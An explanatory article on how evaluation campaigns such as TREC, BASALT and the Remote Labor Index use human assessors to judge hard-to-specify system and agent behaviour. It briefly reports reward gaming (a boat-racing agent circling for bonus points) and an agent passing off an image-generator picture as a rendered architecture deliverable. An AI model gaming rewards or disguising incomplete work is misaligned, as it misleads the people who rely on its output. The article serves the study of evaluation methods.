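# What Shared-Task Campaigns Teach About Judging Hard-to-Specify Agent Behavior

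## What is a shared-task campaign, and why would agent evaluators study one?

A shared task is an evaluation in which many teams run their systems on the same test material and the organizers score the results. Researchers in search, machine translation, text summarization and dialogue have relied on shared tasks since the early 1990s. Most are held in yearly rounds, and a series of rounds is called a campaign. Many campaigns are modeled on the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run for search systems every year since 1992. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, count 22 participating groups in the first round and 73 in 2025.

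People who evaluate AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps, such as browsing, editing files or running code) have reason to study this record because some of the behavior they judge is hard to specify. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out a folder of holiday photographs and keep the good ones. A program can check that the folder got smaller, that no exact duplicates remain, and that nothing vanished from other folders. But nobody has a rule for which of six nearly identical shots of a grandmother is the good one. If the evaluator's rule is "keep the sharpest of each group", an agent will earn full marks for keeping the sharpest shot even if her eyes are shut in it. The person who asked can tell at a glance which shot is good, and a stranger usually can too.

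In a hard-to-specify task, people can recognize success but cannot write it down as a complete rule or program. The usual remedy is to have people, here called assessors, judge what the system did, as the BASALT competition did with agents that play Minecraft. Search has always had the same problem. Users "know it when they see it" but disagree about what they see, according to UMBC's *Test Collections*, a set of university lecture slides.

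Shared-task campaigns already evaluate agents. In UniAgent's *Agent in the Loop*, a current shared task, teams build agents that write passages of the overview papers in which organizers summarize a campaign. The agents run blind, on material from campaigns that have not yet published their overviews. The organizers of those campaigns, independent reviewers, and LLM judges (language models prompted to grade an output in place of a person) assess the texts.

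### One TREC cycle

TREC's classic task, ad hoc search, ran from 1992 to 1999. Systems had the documents in advance but not the questions. The last round, TREC-8, is a good example because Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) give its numbers in full in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*

NIST first hands out documents, in this case about 525,000 newspaper articles, broadcast transcripts and government notices. It then hands out 50 topics, which are written statements of what a user wants to find and are much longer than what a user would type into a search box. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) reproduces a topic from an earlier round, about the effect of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry. According to the topic's last part, the effect may be positive or negative, and "textile industry"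 includes dyeing, weaving and research. The topic writers try each candidate on the documents and discard those with too many or too few relevant results.

Teams have months to develop their systems on training material, but they typically see the test topics only two to three weeks before the deadline, according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, a guide for newcomers. In that time each team submits its runs, each of which is the full set of outputs from one system, here a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for every topic. Scores arrive only after the deadline, so nobody can use them to revise a run and resubmit it. For TREC-8, 41 participants submitted 129 runs.

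Judging every document for every topic would have meant 26 million decisions. Instead, for each topic, NIST merged the 100 top-ranked documents from each of 71 of the runs into a pool, and assessors judged only that pool. Each pool would have held 7,100 documents if the runs hadn't overlapped, but the average was about 1,740, so different systems were finding many of the same documents. In total, the assessors judged 86,830 pairs of topic and document, about one in 300 of those possible. The scoring program treats every document outside the pool as not relevant, which can lower the scores of later systems.

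Most of the NIST assessors are retired intelligence analysts. Where possible, the assessor who wrote a topic also judges its pool, and reads the documents in order of identification number so that a system's ranking cannot influence the judgment. In the ad hoc rounds, assessors marked each document as relevant or not, and one relevant passage was enough for the document to count as relevant. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that judging a single track (one of TREC's separate tasks) usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

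Scores are then calculated from the judgments. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. The best-known TREC score, average precision, combines the two. It is the average, over all the relevant documents, of the precision at each one's rank, with zero for each one the system missed. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system ranks one first and another fourth but misses the remaining one. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The system's overall score is the mean of its average precision over all topics.

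The participants then meet to compare methods, and after an embargo NIST releases the topics, judgments, runs and papers for others to use. TREC has no official winner. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 forbids advertising claims based on TREC results, a restriction most AI leaderboards don't have.

### Where the procedure came from

TREC's method descends from experiments by Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England. In the 1950s, librarians argued fiercely over how to index the many technical reports left over from the war, with hardly any data on either side. In one attempt to gather data, two groups each indexed about 15,000 documents, ran searches, and met to compare the results. Cleverdon (1991) recalls in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that at the end of the second day, the groups were "still arguing about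 the meaning of the first search question".

Cleverdon's first large test avoided the quarrel by not using relevance judgments. He gathered 1,200 questions, each based on one paper among 18,000, and counted a search as successful if it found that paper. The four indexing systems each succeeded 74 to 82 percent of the time. Critics objected that finding the one paper behind a question is a poor measure of whether searchers get what they want, and that the test could not measure how much irrelevant material the search also returned.

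For the second test, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wrote to about 200 researchers who had recently published papers and asked each to state, as a question, the problem that their paper addressed. The works they had cited became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions. The researcher who had written each question then made the final decision on the documents that looked relevant. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, points out that each question had one judge, and that nobody tried to bring several judges into agreement. TREC kept this arrangement. It settles disagreements about relevance by giving one person the final say, but leaves open whether another judge would have ranked the systems differently.

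The outcome surprised even Cleverdon. Single words taken from the documents worked better than nearly all the elaborate indexing languages that experts had designed. This result is a good reason to test rival methods on the same material.

Cranfield's complete judgments did not scale. By the mid-1970s commercial services were searching hundreds of thousands of documents, while researchers still tested on collections of a few thousand or fewer. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975 as part of a plan for a large common test collection, but British research funding could not cover it and the plan was shelved. Voorhees (2007) recounts in *TREC* that the US defense research agency DARPA asked NIST for a big collection in 1991, and NIST proposed a workshop to go with it. Sanderson credits Donna Harman and her colleagues at NIST with the idea that made the collection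 affordable. If the documents and topics cost little or nothing, many teams would run the searches at their own expense, and their runs would supply the pool.

### Translation and summarization

WMT, a shared-task campaign for machine translation, began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference ten years later. Each year the organizers collect recent texts, commission human translations of them and invite teams to translate the same texts by machine. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes the twentieth edition, which covered 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of these, and the organizers collected the output of the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Professional annotators judged the translations, in most language pairs by marking the stretches of text that contained errors. The organizers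 publish the source texts, outputs and judgments. They also score systems with automatic metrics, which are programs that grade outputs without human review, and these scores do not always agree with the human judgments. In 2025 one system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human assessors placed it considerably below the best.

NIST launched the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) in 2001 to evaluate summarization systems. Harman and Over (2002) write in *The DUC Summarization Evaluations* that evaluation in this field "has always presented problems". Two good summaries of the same articles may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is no list of right answers to check against. In the early rounds, assessors compared each system's summary with a human-written one and estimated how much content the two shared. The last round had 32 teams from 11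 countries, and Dang (2007) thanks ten assessors. NIST's *DUC 2007 Guidelines* gave teams two weeks with the test data for the main task and scheduled the results for four weeks later. In 2008 DUC became a track of a broader campaign, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which NIST has since merged back into TREC.

### Comparing systems and reusing judgments

The organizers of a campaign use its judgments to compare the systems that took part. Afterwards, anyone can reuse the judgments to score other systems, including ones built later.

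Comparison is the more forgiving of the two, because assessors judge the competing outputs under the same instructions and a strict assessor is strict with every system. The scores only have to put the systems in the right order. The best fully automatic run in TREC-8 had a mean average precision of 0.33, which means little except in comparison with other scores on the same topics and documents. Voorhees warns against using TREC scores from different years to measure progress, since the test collection changes as well as the systems.

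Much of a test collection's value comes from reuse. A researcher with an old TREC collection can try ten variants of a search engine in an afternoon without hiring anyone. Sanderson looked at 40 of the 60 papers from the 2004 meeting of SIGIR, a leading search conference, and found that 28 used TREC collections. However, a new system may return documents that no assessor ever read, and the scoring program will mark them as wrong even if they are good. A collection is therefore called "reusable", in the technical sense, if it scores systems fairly even when they had no part in building it. This can matter within a single campaign too. In TREC-8, 58 of the 129 runs contributed nothing to the pools, so their scores rested entirely on judgments of documents that other runs had contributed.

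An article that an assessor judged in 1999 is the same article when a search engine returns it today, so the judgment can be reused. But Soboroff and Awad concede that current methods for judging generated text "do not create reusable test collections", because nobody can match a new answer against the ones that assessors have already read.

Only some judgments of agents can be reused, though this is an argument by analogy and not something the campaigns measured. If the owner of the holiday photographs marks the good ones once, those marks can be used to score every later agent, just as relevance judgments can be reused. A verdict on how an agent did the job, such as whether it asked before deleting or explained itself clearly, applies only to that performance. If assessors judge twenty agents this way, evaluators can rank those twenty, but to add another they must call the assessors back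 or find a substitute for them.

### Kendall's tau

To find out whether a change in the judging matters, researchers score the same systems twice, for example with two different sets of assessors, and compare the two rankings. The standard measure for this is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. When there are no ties,

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order ÷ all pairs).

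If one set of assessors ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, two of the ten pairs (A with B and D with E) are in opposite order, so tau is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and a tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, about what random ordering would produce.

Twenty-five systems make 300 pairs. If two rankings put 24 of those pairs in opposite order, that is 8 percent, and tau is 1 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.84. So a tau of 0.84 means the rankings agree on 92 percent of the pairs, not 84 percent.

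Voorhees and colleagues list some weaknesses of tau. With few systems it is coarse (with five, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2), and it penalizes a swap between two systems with nearly equal scores as heavily as a swap between a good system and a bad one. The position of a swap in the ranking also makes no difference. In the example above, swapping A and B at the top lowers tau as much as swapping D and E at the bottom, though anyone using the ranking to choose a system cares mainly about the top. Soboroff mentions variants that give the top more weight, but plain tau remains the common choice.

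### What agent evaluators inherit

Agent benchmarks that rely on human judgment now face four problems that these campaigns faced earlier. Assessors disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, so a ranking may depend on who did the judging. They judge only some of the outputs, so a later system may get no credit for good work that nobody judged. Teams that can test repeatedly against the same leaderboard may raise their scores without building better systems. A score may also keep the same name for years while the test material, assessors or scoring program changes.

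Assessors are slow and expensive, which also raises the question of whether a program could do their job. For 2026, NIST added AutoJudge, a TREC track that ranks LLM judges by how closely their results match those of human assessors.

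## What happened when a campaign had people judge agents?

In 2021 and 2022, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted the MineRL BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks). Teams built agents that play the video game Minecraft, and assessors watched videos to decide which agent had done better. BASALT was structured like a TREC track, but its assessors judged several minutes of behavior instead of a document.

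Game-playing agents usually learn from a reward function, a program that awards points for progress, and a poorly chosen one can teach them the wrong behavior. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race. BASALT's organizers therefore chose tasks for which a reward function would be hard to write, and hoped teams would train their agents on human feedback instead.

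### Four tasks in plain English

Each task was a short text, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) reproduce the second round's wording in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. In the first task, the agent has three minutes to find a cave and may not dig down from the surface to make one. In the second, it must build "a beautiful waterfall" and then move to where it can take a scenic picture of it. The picture is whatever is on the agent's screen when it ends the game. In the third, it must build an animal pen next to a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of the same kind inside. In the last, it must build a new house "in the style of the village", though the organizers preferred slight deviations to an exact copy. While building the pen or the house, the agent must not harm the village, so it may not take animals from existing pens or attack villagers.

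A program could count the animals in a pen. It would have a much harder time with "beautiful" or "in the style of".

Teams could use almost any method, as long as they took no extra information from the game's internals. The organizers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks and a baseline agent that imitated them. After the deadline, they ran every agent in the same set of test worlds and recorded it. An assessor then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and said which had done better or called a draw.

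### From verdicts to a ranking

If every agent met every other equally often, the organizers could just count wins. With uneven matches, a win over a strong agent should count for more than a win over a weak one. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, has also used. It gives each agent a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

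P(A beats B) = a ÷ (a + b),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Suppose A wins 30 of its 40 matches against B, and B wins 20 of its 30 against C. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6/8 is 75 percent and 2/3 is 67 percent. They also imply that A would beat C in 6/7 of matches, or 86 percent, although nobody has compared the two.

Only the ratios matter, so 60, 20 and 10 would work equally well. Leaderboards usually show the logarithm of the strength, so a given difference in score means the same odds anywhere on the scale. Real verdicts rarely fit a set of strengths exactly. If A and C also met and A won only 60 percent of the time, no three strengths would reproduce all the results, and a program would look for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

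BASALT used TrueSkill, a related system that Microsoft researchers designed for rating players of online games. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Each verdict changes the estimates for both agents, with larger changes to more uncertain estimates. The system can handle draws, and organizers can use the uncertainty to choose the next match. Shah and colleagues planned to pick whichever pairing would add the most information and to stop once the ranking was reasonably stable.

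Both models give each agent a single strength that applies against every opponent. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, the models will still rank them, but the ranking will mean little. A chain of matches must also connect every agent to every other. Two groups with no matches between them can't be placed on a common scale, and if only one agent links them, any comparison between the groups depends entirely on that agent's matches.

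The scores also depend on which agents are compared. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that the scores have no meaning outside that group, which makes them hard to compare across years. The team KAIROS averaged 0.67 in 2021 and −0.36 in 2022, but it had built a different agent for the second round and faced different opponents, so the two scores don't show which agent was better.

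### What won

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The organizers computed TrueSkill scores for each task, shifted them so that the average entrant scored zero, and averaged them across tasks.

| Task (2021) | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
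| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS came first because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks alone, it would have averaged about −0.05 and come fourth, behind mina. Whether it had the best agent therefore depends on how much weight the waterfall task should get, which collecting more judgments of the videos cannot determine.

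The organizers had planned to divide each task's scores by their standard deviation so that all four tasks would carry equal weight. But nearly everyone failed the house task in much the same way, and dividing by such a small standard deviation would have turned noise into large differences. The organizers therefore set the minimum divisor to 1.

The winning methods were not quite what the organizers had hoped to encourage. None of the top teams used live human feedback in training. KAIROS wrote a program that used an image classifier, trained on about 82,000 labeled pictures, to switch between subtasks, some learned and some scripted. Obsidian's agents learned purely by imitating the recordings. NotYourRL meant to train a reward model on human preferences but ran short of time and generated the preferences by rule, such as always preferring clips of people to clips of agents. The reward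 model predicted these preferences with over 80 percent accuracy on every task but made no visible difference to the agent's behavior, so the team left it out.

In 2022 participants could start from VPT, a model that had already learned to move around in Minecraft. The winner, GoUp, used VPT for movement, trained detectors to spot caves, animals and flat ground, and scripted much of the rest, including how to build walls and doors. The assessors saw only videos, so a scripted wall could score as well as a learned one. KAIROS entered an agent that learned from human preferences, which was closer to the spirit of the competition. It finished slightly below the organizers' baseline but received a research prize. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that competitors can usually climb a leaderboard by means that have little to do with its purpose.

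The 2022 organizers also entered two expert players and an agent that pressed keys at random. The players averaged 2.43 and 2.17, GoUp 0.73, the runner-up UniTeam 0.13, the baseline −0.32 and the random agent −1.35. GoUp's score was closer to the baseline's than to the weaker player's.

### Who judged, and how consistently

The organizers of the 2021 round hired a small pool of contractors to make thousands of comparisons. The retrospective thanks eight people for this work. In 2022 the organizers moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, where they accepted only workers who had long, nearly perfect records and passed a quiz on Minecraft. Each assessor had to justify every verdict in writing. The organizers read the justifications and threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 answers from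 65 assessors, none of whom supplied more than about a tenth of the total. Milani and colleagues recommend written justifications to anyone who runs such a competition.

Neither retrospective reports how often two assessors agreed about the same pair of videos. The closest substitute is the share of draws, which fell from 80 percent in 2021 to between 28 and 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues take this as support for the new setup, though they admit the change of workforce may explain it. The agents had also improved, and the pool included two experts and a random agent, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. A draw rate shows how often assessors saw a difference worth reporting, but two assessors can both see a clear difference and prefer opposite videos.

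### Would a second evaluation give the same ranking?

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that human judgment is unscientific because nobody can repeat it exactly. They conceded that their evaluation was not replicable, meaning that repeating it would not give exactly the same scores, since different people will not give identical verdicts. But they expected to make it reproducible, meaning that repeating it would give similar and consistent results, by showing assessors calibration examples and collecting enough verdicts for the noise to average out.

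The 2022 results support them on the large differences. On all four tasks, the two human players took the top two places and the random agent came last. A competent group of assessors would be very unlikely to reverse those placements.

On small differences their case is much weaker. TrueSkill put the standard deviation of a 2021 entry's score at about 0.7 per task. If errors on the four tasks are independent, the average has a standard deviation of up to 0.35, and only 0.12 separated first place from third. The organizers themselves thought that a second evaluation might well reorder the top three. They considered the gap between those teams and the rest to be large, but from third to fourth it was 0.50, about the size of the uncertainty in a difference between two such averages. (This is a rough estimate, since it ignores any errors the two teams share.)

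TrueSkill's uncertainty also leaves out how much the ranking depends on who judges. More verdicts from the same eight people would reduce the uncertainty, but would not show whether another eight would prefer different waterfalls. The organizers could have tested this by splitting the 65 assessors from 2022 into two groups, ranking the agents from each group's verdicts and computing Kendall's tau between the rankings. Neither retrospective describes such a test.

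The 2021 round accidentally produced a second ranking. During the competition, participants and volunteers compared videos for a public leaderboard, and its order was completely different from the final ranking. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to too few comparisons, which is plausible, and advise future organizers to make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it. This informal judging was evidently not reproducible, and it gave teams bad guidance while they were still working on their agents.

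A reproducible ranking may still reward the wrong thing if assessors consistently overrate some showy feature. The proposal sets this worry aside, arguing that the participants' job was to please the assessors, but adds that in real applications someone would have to check the judgments against real-world value.

The evaluation took longer than the two weeks planned in the proposal, which budgeted about $100 per submission. The organizers announced the winners only about a week before the conference workshop, and they recommend that others allow three months.

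### Reusing the verdicts

After the second round, the organizers published its data as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe two collections in *BEDD*. The first contains nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, made up of 26 million pairs of a screen image and the player's action. The second contains the 3,049 pairwise judgments, which took 273 hours of labor, or a little over five minutes each. Each judgment comes with the two videos, the judge's written reason, and answers to more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human-like.

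These answers show differences that an overall verdict hides. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as reliably as the human players, but assessors rated it well below them on its choice of location and the quality of its picture. The random agent scored badly on nearly everything except avoiding harm, but an agent can avoid damaging a village without achieving anything.

Milani and colleagues hoped the dataset would serve as a fixed leaderboard. A researcher could record a new agent in the same test worlds and have assessors compare it with the stored videos of 17 earlier agents, without paying for new comparisons among those 17. The team also hoped others would use the judgments to build automated evaluations that give quick feedback during development, with people still making the final judgments.

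This is only partial reuse, since every new agent still needs new verdicts. The new assessors would also have to judge roughly as the old ones did, or the new agent's score would not be comparable with the old scores. Once agents can beat all the 2022 entries, matches against those entries will be little help in finding the best new agent, and only the two human players will still be useful opponents.

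### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, is a benchmark that relies on people to judge agents' work. It contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and input files. Three assessors independently compare what it delivers with the professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job, and the majority verdict stands. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

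Detailed checklists failed in early trials because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The assessors therefore give an overall verdict and justify it in writing. They spend 11 minutes on average, including time spent opening files. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture should have been rendered from the 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

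Every agent is compared with the same professional work, so the automation rate, unlike a BASALT score, does not depend on which other agents take part. At release the best agent reached 2.5 percent. By July 2026, the rates were 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise may come from a better setup, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize their drafts. An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The benchmark leaves much of a freelancer's job untested. Its tasks are well defined and self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What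 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and it excludes any project that requires talking to the client.

Mazeika and colleagues report that assessors agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether a deliverable passed. Almost every deliverable failed at the time, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two assessors who each passed a random 2.5 percent of deliverables would agree 95 percent of the time. The assessors also compared agents' deliverables in pairs, choosing one or calling a tie, and agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random answers. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9 percent of cases, so in most disagreements one assessor chose a winner and the other called a tie. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the pass-or-fail question to drop as agents' work improves, and suggest using more experienced assessors and giving them more time per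 project.

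## When assessors disagree, can the ranking still be trusted?

BASALT's organizers never tested whether judgments from two different groups would rank the same agents the same way. Search researchers have run this kind of test many times, because the oldest complaint about their test collections is that relevance is subjective. In her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees accepts that judgments differ between assessors, and even for one assessor at different times. In the 1990s she studied whether these differences change which system ranks higher.

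### Voorhees's experiment

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, conference paper 1998, journal version 2000) used TREC-4, the 1995 round. Each topic's author had already judged its pool of documents, and NIST asked two more people to judge each topic independently. *Experiment 1*, a slide from a NIST talk on the study, gives the total number of assessors as fourteen. Where a pool held more than 200 relevant or 200 non-relevant documents, the new assessors saw a random 200 of that kind. Voorhees dropped one topic because a new assessor found nothing relevant to it, which left 48.

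To measure agreement, she divided the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant by the number that at least one of them did. The overlap with the original assessors was only 0.42 for one set of new assessors and 0.49 for the other. If two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant, an overlap of 0.45 means they have about 62 in common.

Even these figures overstate how much the assessors agreed. The samples contained 91 percent of the documents that the original assessors had accepted but only 14 percent of those they had rejected, so they left out most of the documents that a new assessor would have added. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) corrects for this and estimates overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350 for the whole pools.

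Each of the 48 topics has three sets of judgments, so there are 3^48 ways to choose one set per topic, and each choice is a test collection that NIST might have ended up with. Voorhees scored the TREC-4 runs with many of these collections and compared the rankings. NIST's *Consistency*, another slide from the talk, gives the mean Kendall's tau as 0.938. Thirty-three runs searched the full collection, which makes 528 pairs of runs, so two such rankings would typically order about 16 of those pairs differently.

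Changing assessors could raise or lower a run's average precision considerably, but the other runs' scores mostly moved in the same direction, so the ranking changed much less.

The result has held in other settings. For TREC-6, Voorhees compared NIST's judgments with those of a University of Waterloo team, whose members had judged documents while preparing their own run. The tau was about 0.89, still high for assessors with a different background and way of working. In question answering, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.96 between rankings that each relied on one judge per question. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had found the same pattern in the 1960s, with overlaps of 31 and 33 percent.

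### Why the order survives

One reason is that a strict assessor costs every system credit, so the differences between systems change less than the scores do.

Lesk and Salton suggested another explanation, that people disagree mainly about borderline documents. The TREC-4 judgments support this. When most systems had ranked a document near the top and the first assessor called it relevant, the second almost always agreed. For relevant documents far down the rankings, the second assessor disagreed about half the time. Average precision depends heavily on the top of the list, so a lot of the disagreement has little effect on it.

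Averaging explains the rest. Surprising verdicts may help one system on one topic and its rival on the next, so much of their effect cancels out over 48 topics. The amount that cancels out can be calculated.

Suppose two systems attempt the same n tasks and k assessors score each output. The difference between the systems varies for two reasons. First, one system may be truly better on some tasks and worse on others. Let s_task be the standard deviation of this true difference from task to task. Second, each assessor's score differs from the output's true score, meaning the average that all suitable assessors would give, by a random error with standard deviation s_assessor. Averaging k assessors divides the variance of the error by k. The difference between two outputs contains two such errors, one for each output, so the variance on a single task is s_task² + 2·s_assessor²/k. Averaging over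 n tasks divides this by n:

variance of the mean difference = s_task²/n + 2·s_assessor²/(n·k).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. If an assessor marks both outputs down by the same amount, that amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so s_assessor covers only the errors that do not cancel.

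Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, s_task is 0.30, and s_assessor is 0.25. The last column also assumes that one system is truly better by 0.05 and that the errors are normally distributed.

| Tasks | Assessors per output | Judgments | Standard error | Chance of ranking the worse system first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.066 | 22% |
| 50 | 3 | 300 | 0.051 | 16% |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 | 12% |
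| 150 | 1 | 300 | 0.038 | 9% |

With 300 judgments available, it is better to judge 150 tasks once than 50 tasks three times. No number of assessors on 50 tasks would do as well as a single assessor on 150, because extra assessors shrink only the second term of the formula, while extra tasks shrink both.

### How many topics are enough?

Voorhees kept the topics fixed and changed only the assessors. Her tau of 0.938 is therefore evidence about the second term of the formula, but it doesn't show whether 48 other topics would have produced the same ranking. In search, the choice of topics is usually the larger worry. According to *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, random noise in evaluations comes mainly from the topics, though documents and assessors also contribute.

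In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used TREC results to estimate how often a second set of topics of the same size would reverse the ranking of two systems. They measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. The error rates were higher than they had expected, especially with few topics. It took about 50 topics before a difference of 0.05 reliably showed which system was better.

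*Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (Rahman, Kutlu and Lease, 2020) brings together other researchers' proposals for the minimum number of topics, which vary widely. Rankings from 5 or 10 topics are relatively unstable, and several studies put the minimum at 25. One study recommends 150, and Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen thought 250 acceptable but wanted 1,000 for reliable results. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers wanted to find out. Putting a broad field of systems in roughly the right order takes far fewer topics than establishing that one good system beats another.

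A ranking that is roughly right can also have a noticeable share of its runs in the wrong order. *Fewer Topics?* reproduces an experiment that ranked the TREC-8 runs on subsets of the 50 topics. A typical subset needed 22 topics to reach a tau of 0.8 with the full ranking, which means that one pair of runs in ten is in a different order. The best possible subset needed only six topics, but finding it required the results for all 50.

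### Biases that never average out

The formula assumes that assessors' errors don't depend on which system produced the output. Suppose that all the assessors overrate long answers, and that system A writes longer answers than B. If this gives A an undeserved advantage of 0.05, the measured difference approaches the true difference plus 0.05 as the organizers add tasks and assessors. If B is truly better by 0.03, A will appear to win by 0.02. A larger evaluation shrinks the standard error, which makes the organizers more confident in the wrong ranking.

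A high tau between two groups of assessors is no protection, since both may share the bias.

Personal tastes are an intermediate case because they average out as the number of assessors grows, but not as the number of tasks does. Suppose eight assessors, the number BASALT's first round relied on, split the 150 tasks equally, with one assessor judging both outputs on each task. If each assessor has a personal leaning toward one system, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across assessors, this adds 0.10²/8 to the variance. The standard error rises from 0.038 to 0.052, about what 50 tasks with three assessors gave without such leanings.

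Real assessors have biases of both kinds. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) found that large-scale relevance labels were affected by fatigue, time of day, anchoring on earlier material and a bias toward the left side. They object to calling all this "error", since it fits what is known about human perception and attention. Such an effect biases a ranking if it favors a particular system. If one agent's video always appears on the left, a left-side bias favors that agent, whereas random placement turns the bias into noise. TREC shows documents in order of identification number, which does the same for fatigue and anchoring.

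### Judges who lack the knowledge

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, asked whether judges have to be experts. "Gold" judges were task experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were task experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the three groups was low throughout. Replacing gold judges with silver ones barely affected the ranking, with a tau of 0.96 or 0.94 depending on the score. With bronze judges, tau fell to 0.73 or 0.66, so 14 to 17 percent of system pairs changed order. Bailey and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as small but consistent, and conclude that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute.

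Palotti and colleagues found a larger effect in health search. They used a 2015 task from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, with queries that imitated those of people trying to diagnose their own symptoms. Five paid medical students made the official judgments. Where two of them had judged the same query, replacing one's labels with the other's barely changed the ranking, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.95. But only 13 of the 66 queries had a second judge, and the labels for the rest stayed the same, so the high tau is weaker evidence than it looks.

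The researchers then had unpaid medical students and laypeople judge documents from 44 of the queries. The unpaid students' judgments produced system rankings that correlated with the paid students' at a tau of 0.64 to 0.81, and the laypeople's at 0.67 to 0.75. This agreement is poor, since randomly assigned labels reached 0.60 with systems ranked by mean average precision, compared with 0.64 for the unpaid students.

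The unpaid students' mistakes were systematic: they tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, while the paid students considered whether it would support the right diagnosis. A search engine that is good at matching words benefits from these mistakes on every topic, so adding topics would not have removed the bias.

### When errors depend on the system

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* distinguishes the size of the errors from their effect on the ranking. The researchers used the original TREC-4 judgments to simulate a second assessor in two ways, then compared the results with those from a real second assessor.

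In the simpler simulation, every document the first assessor had called relevant had the same chance of changing to non-relevant, and every non-relevant document had the same chance of changing to relevant. The systems scored half or less of what they had scored with the real second assessor's judgments. But all systems lost similar amounts, and tau between the simulated ranking and the real assessor's was still 0.91 to 0.92.

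The more realistic simulation accounted for a second assessor being more likely to accept a document that many systems rank highly. Its scores were close to the real ones, with a typical error of 0.015 to 0.035 instead of more than 0.10, but tau fell to between 0.85 and 0.87. When similar systems all retrieve a document, it ranks highly across the field, so the simulation gave those systems extra credit and penalized unusual ones, such as runs built by hand.

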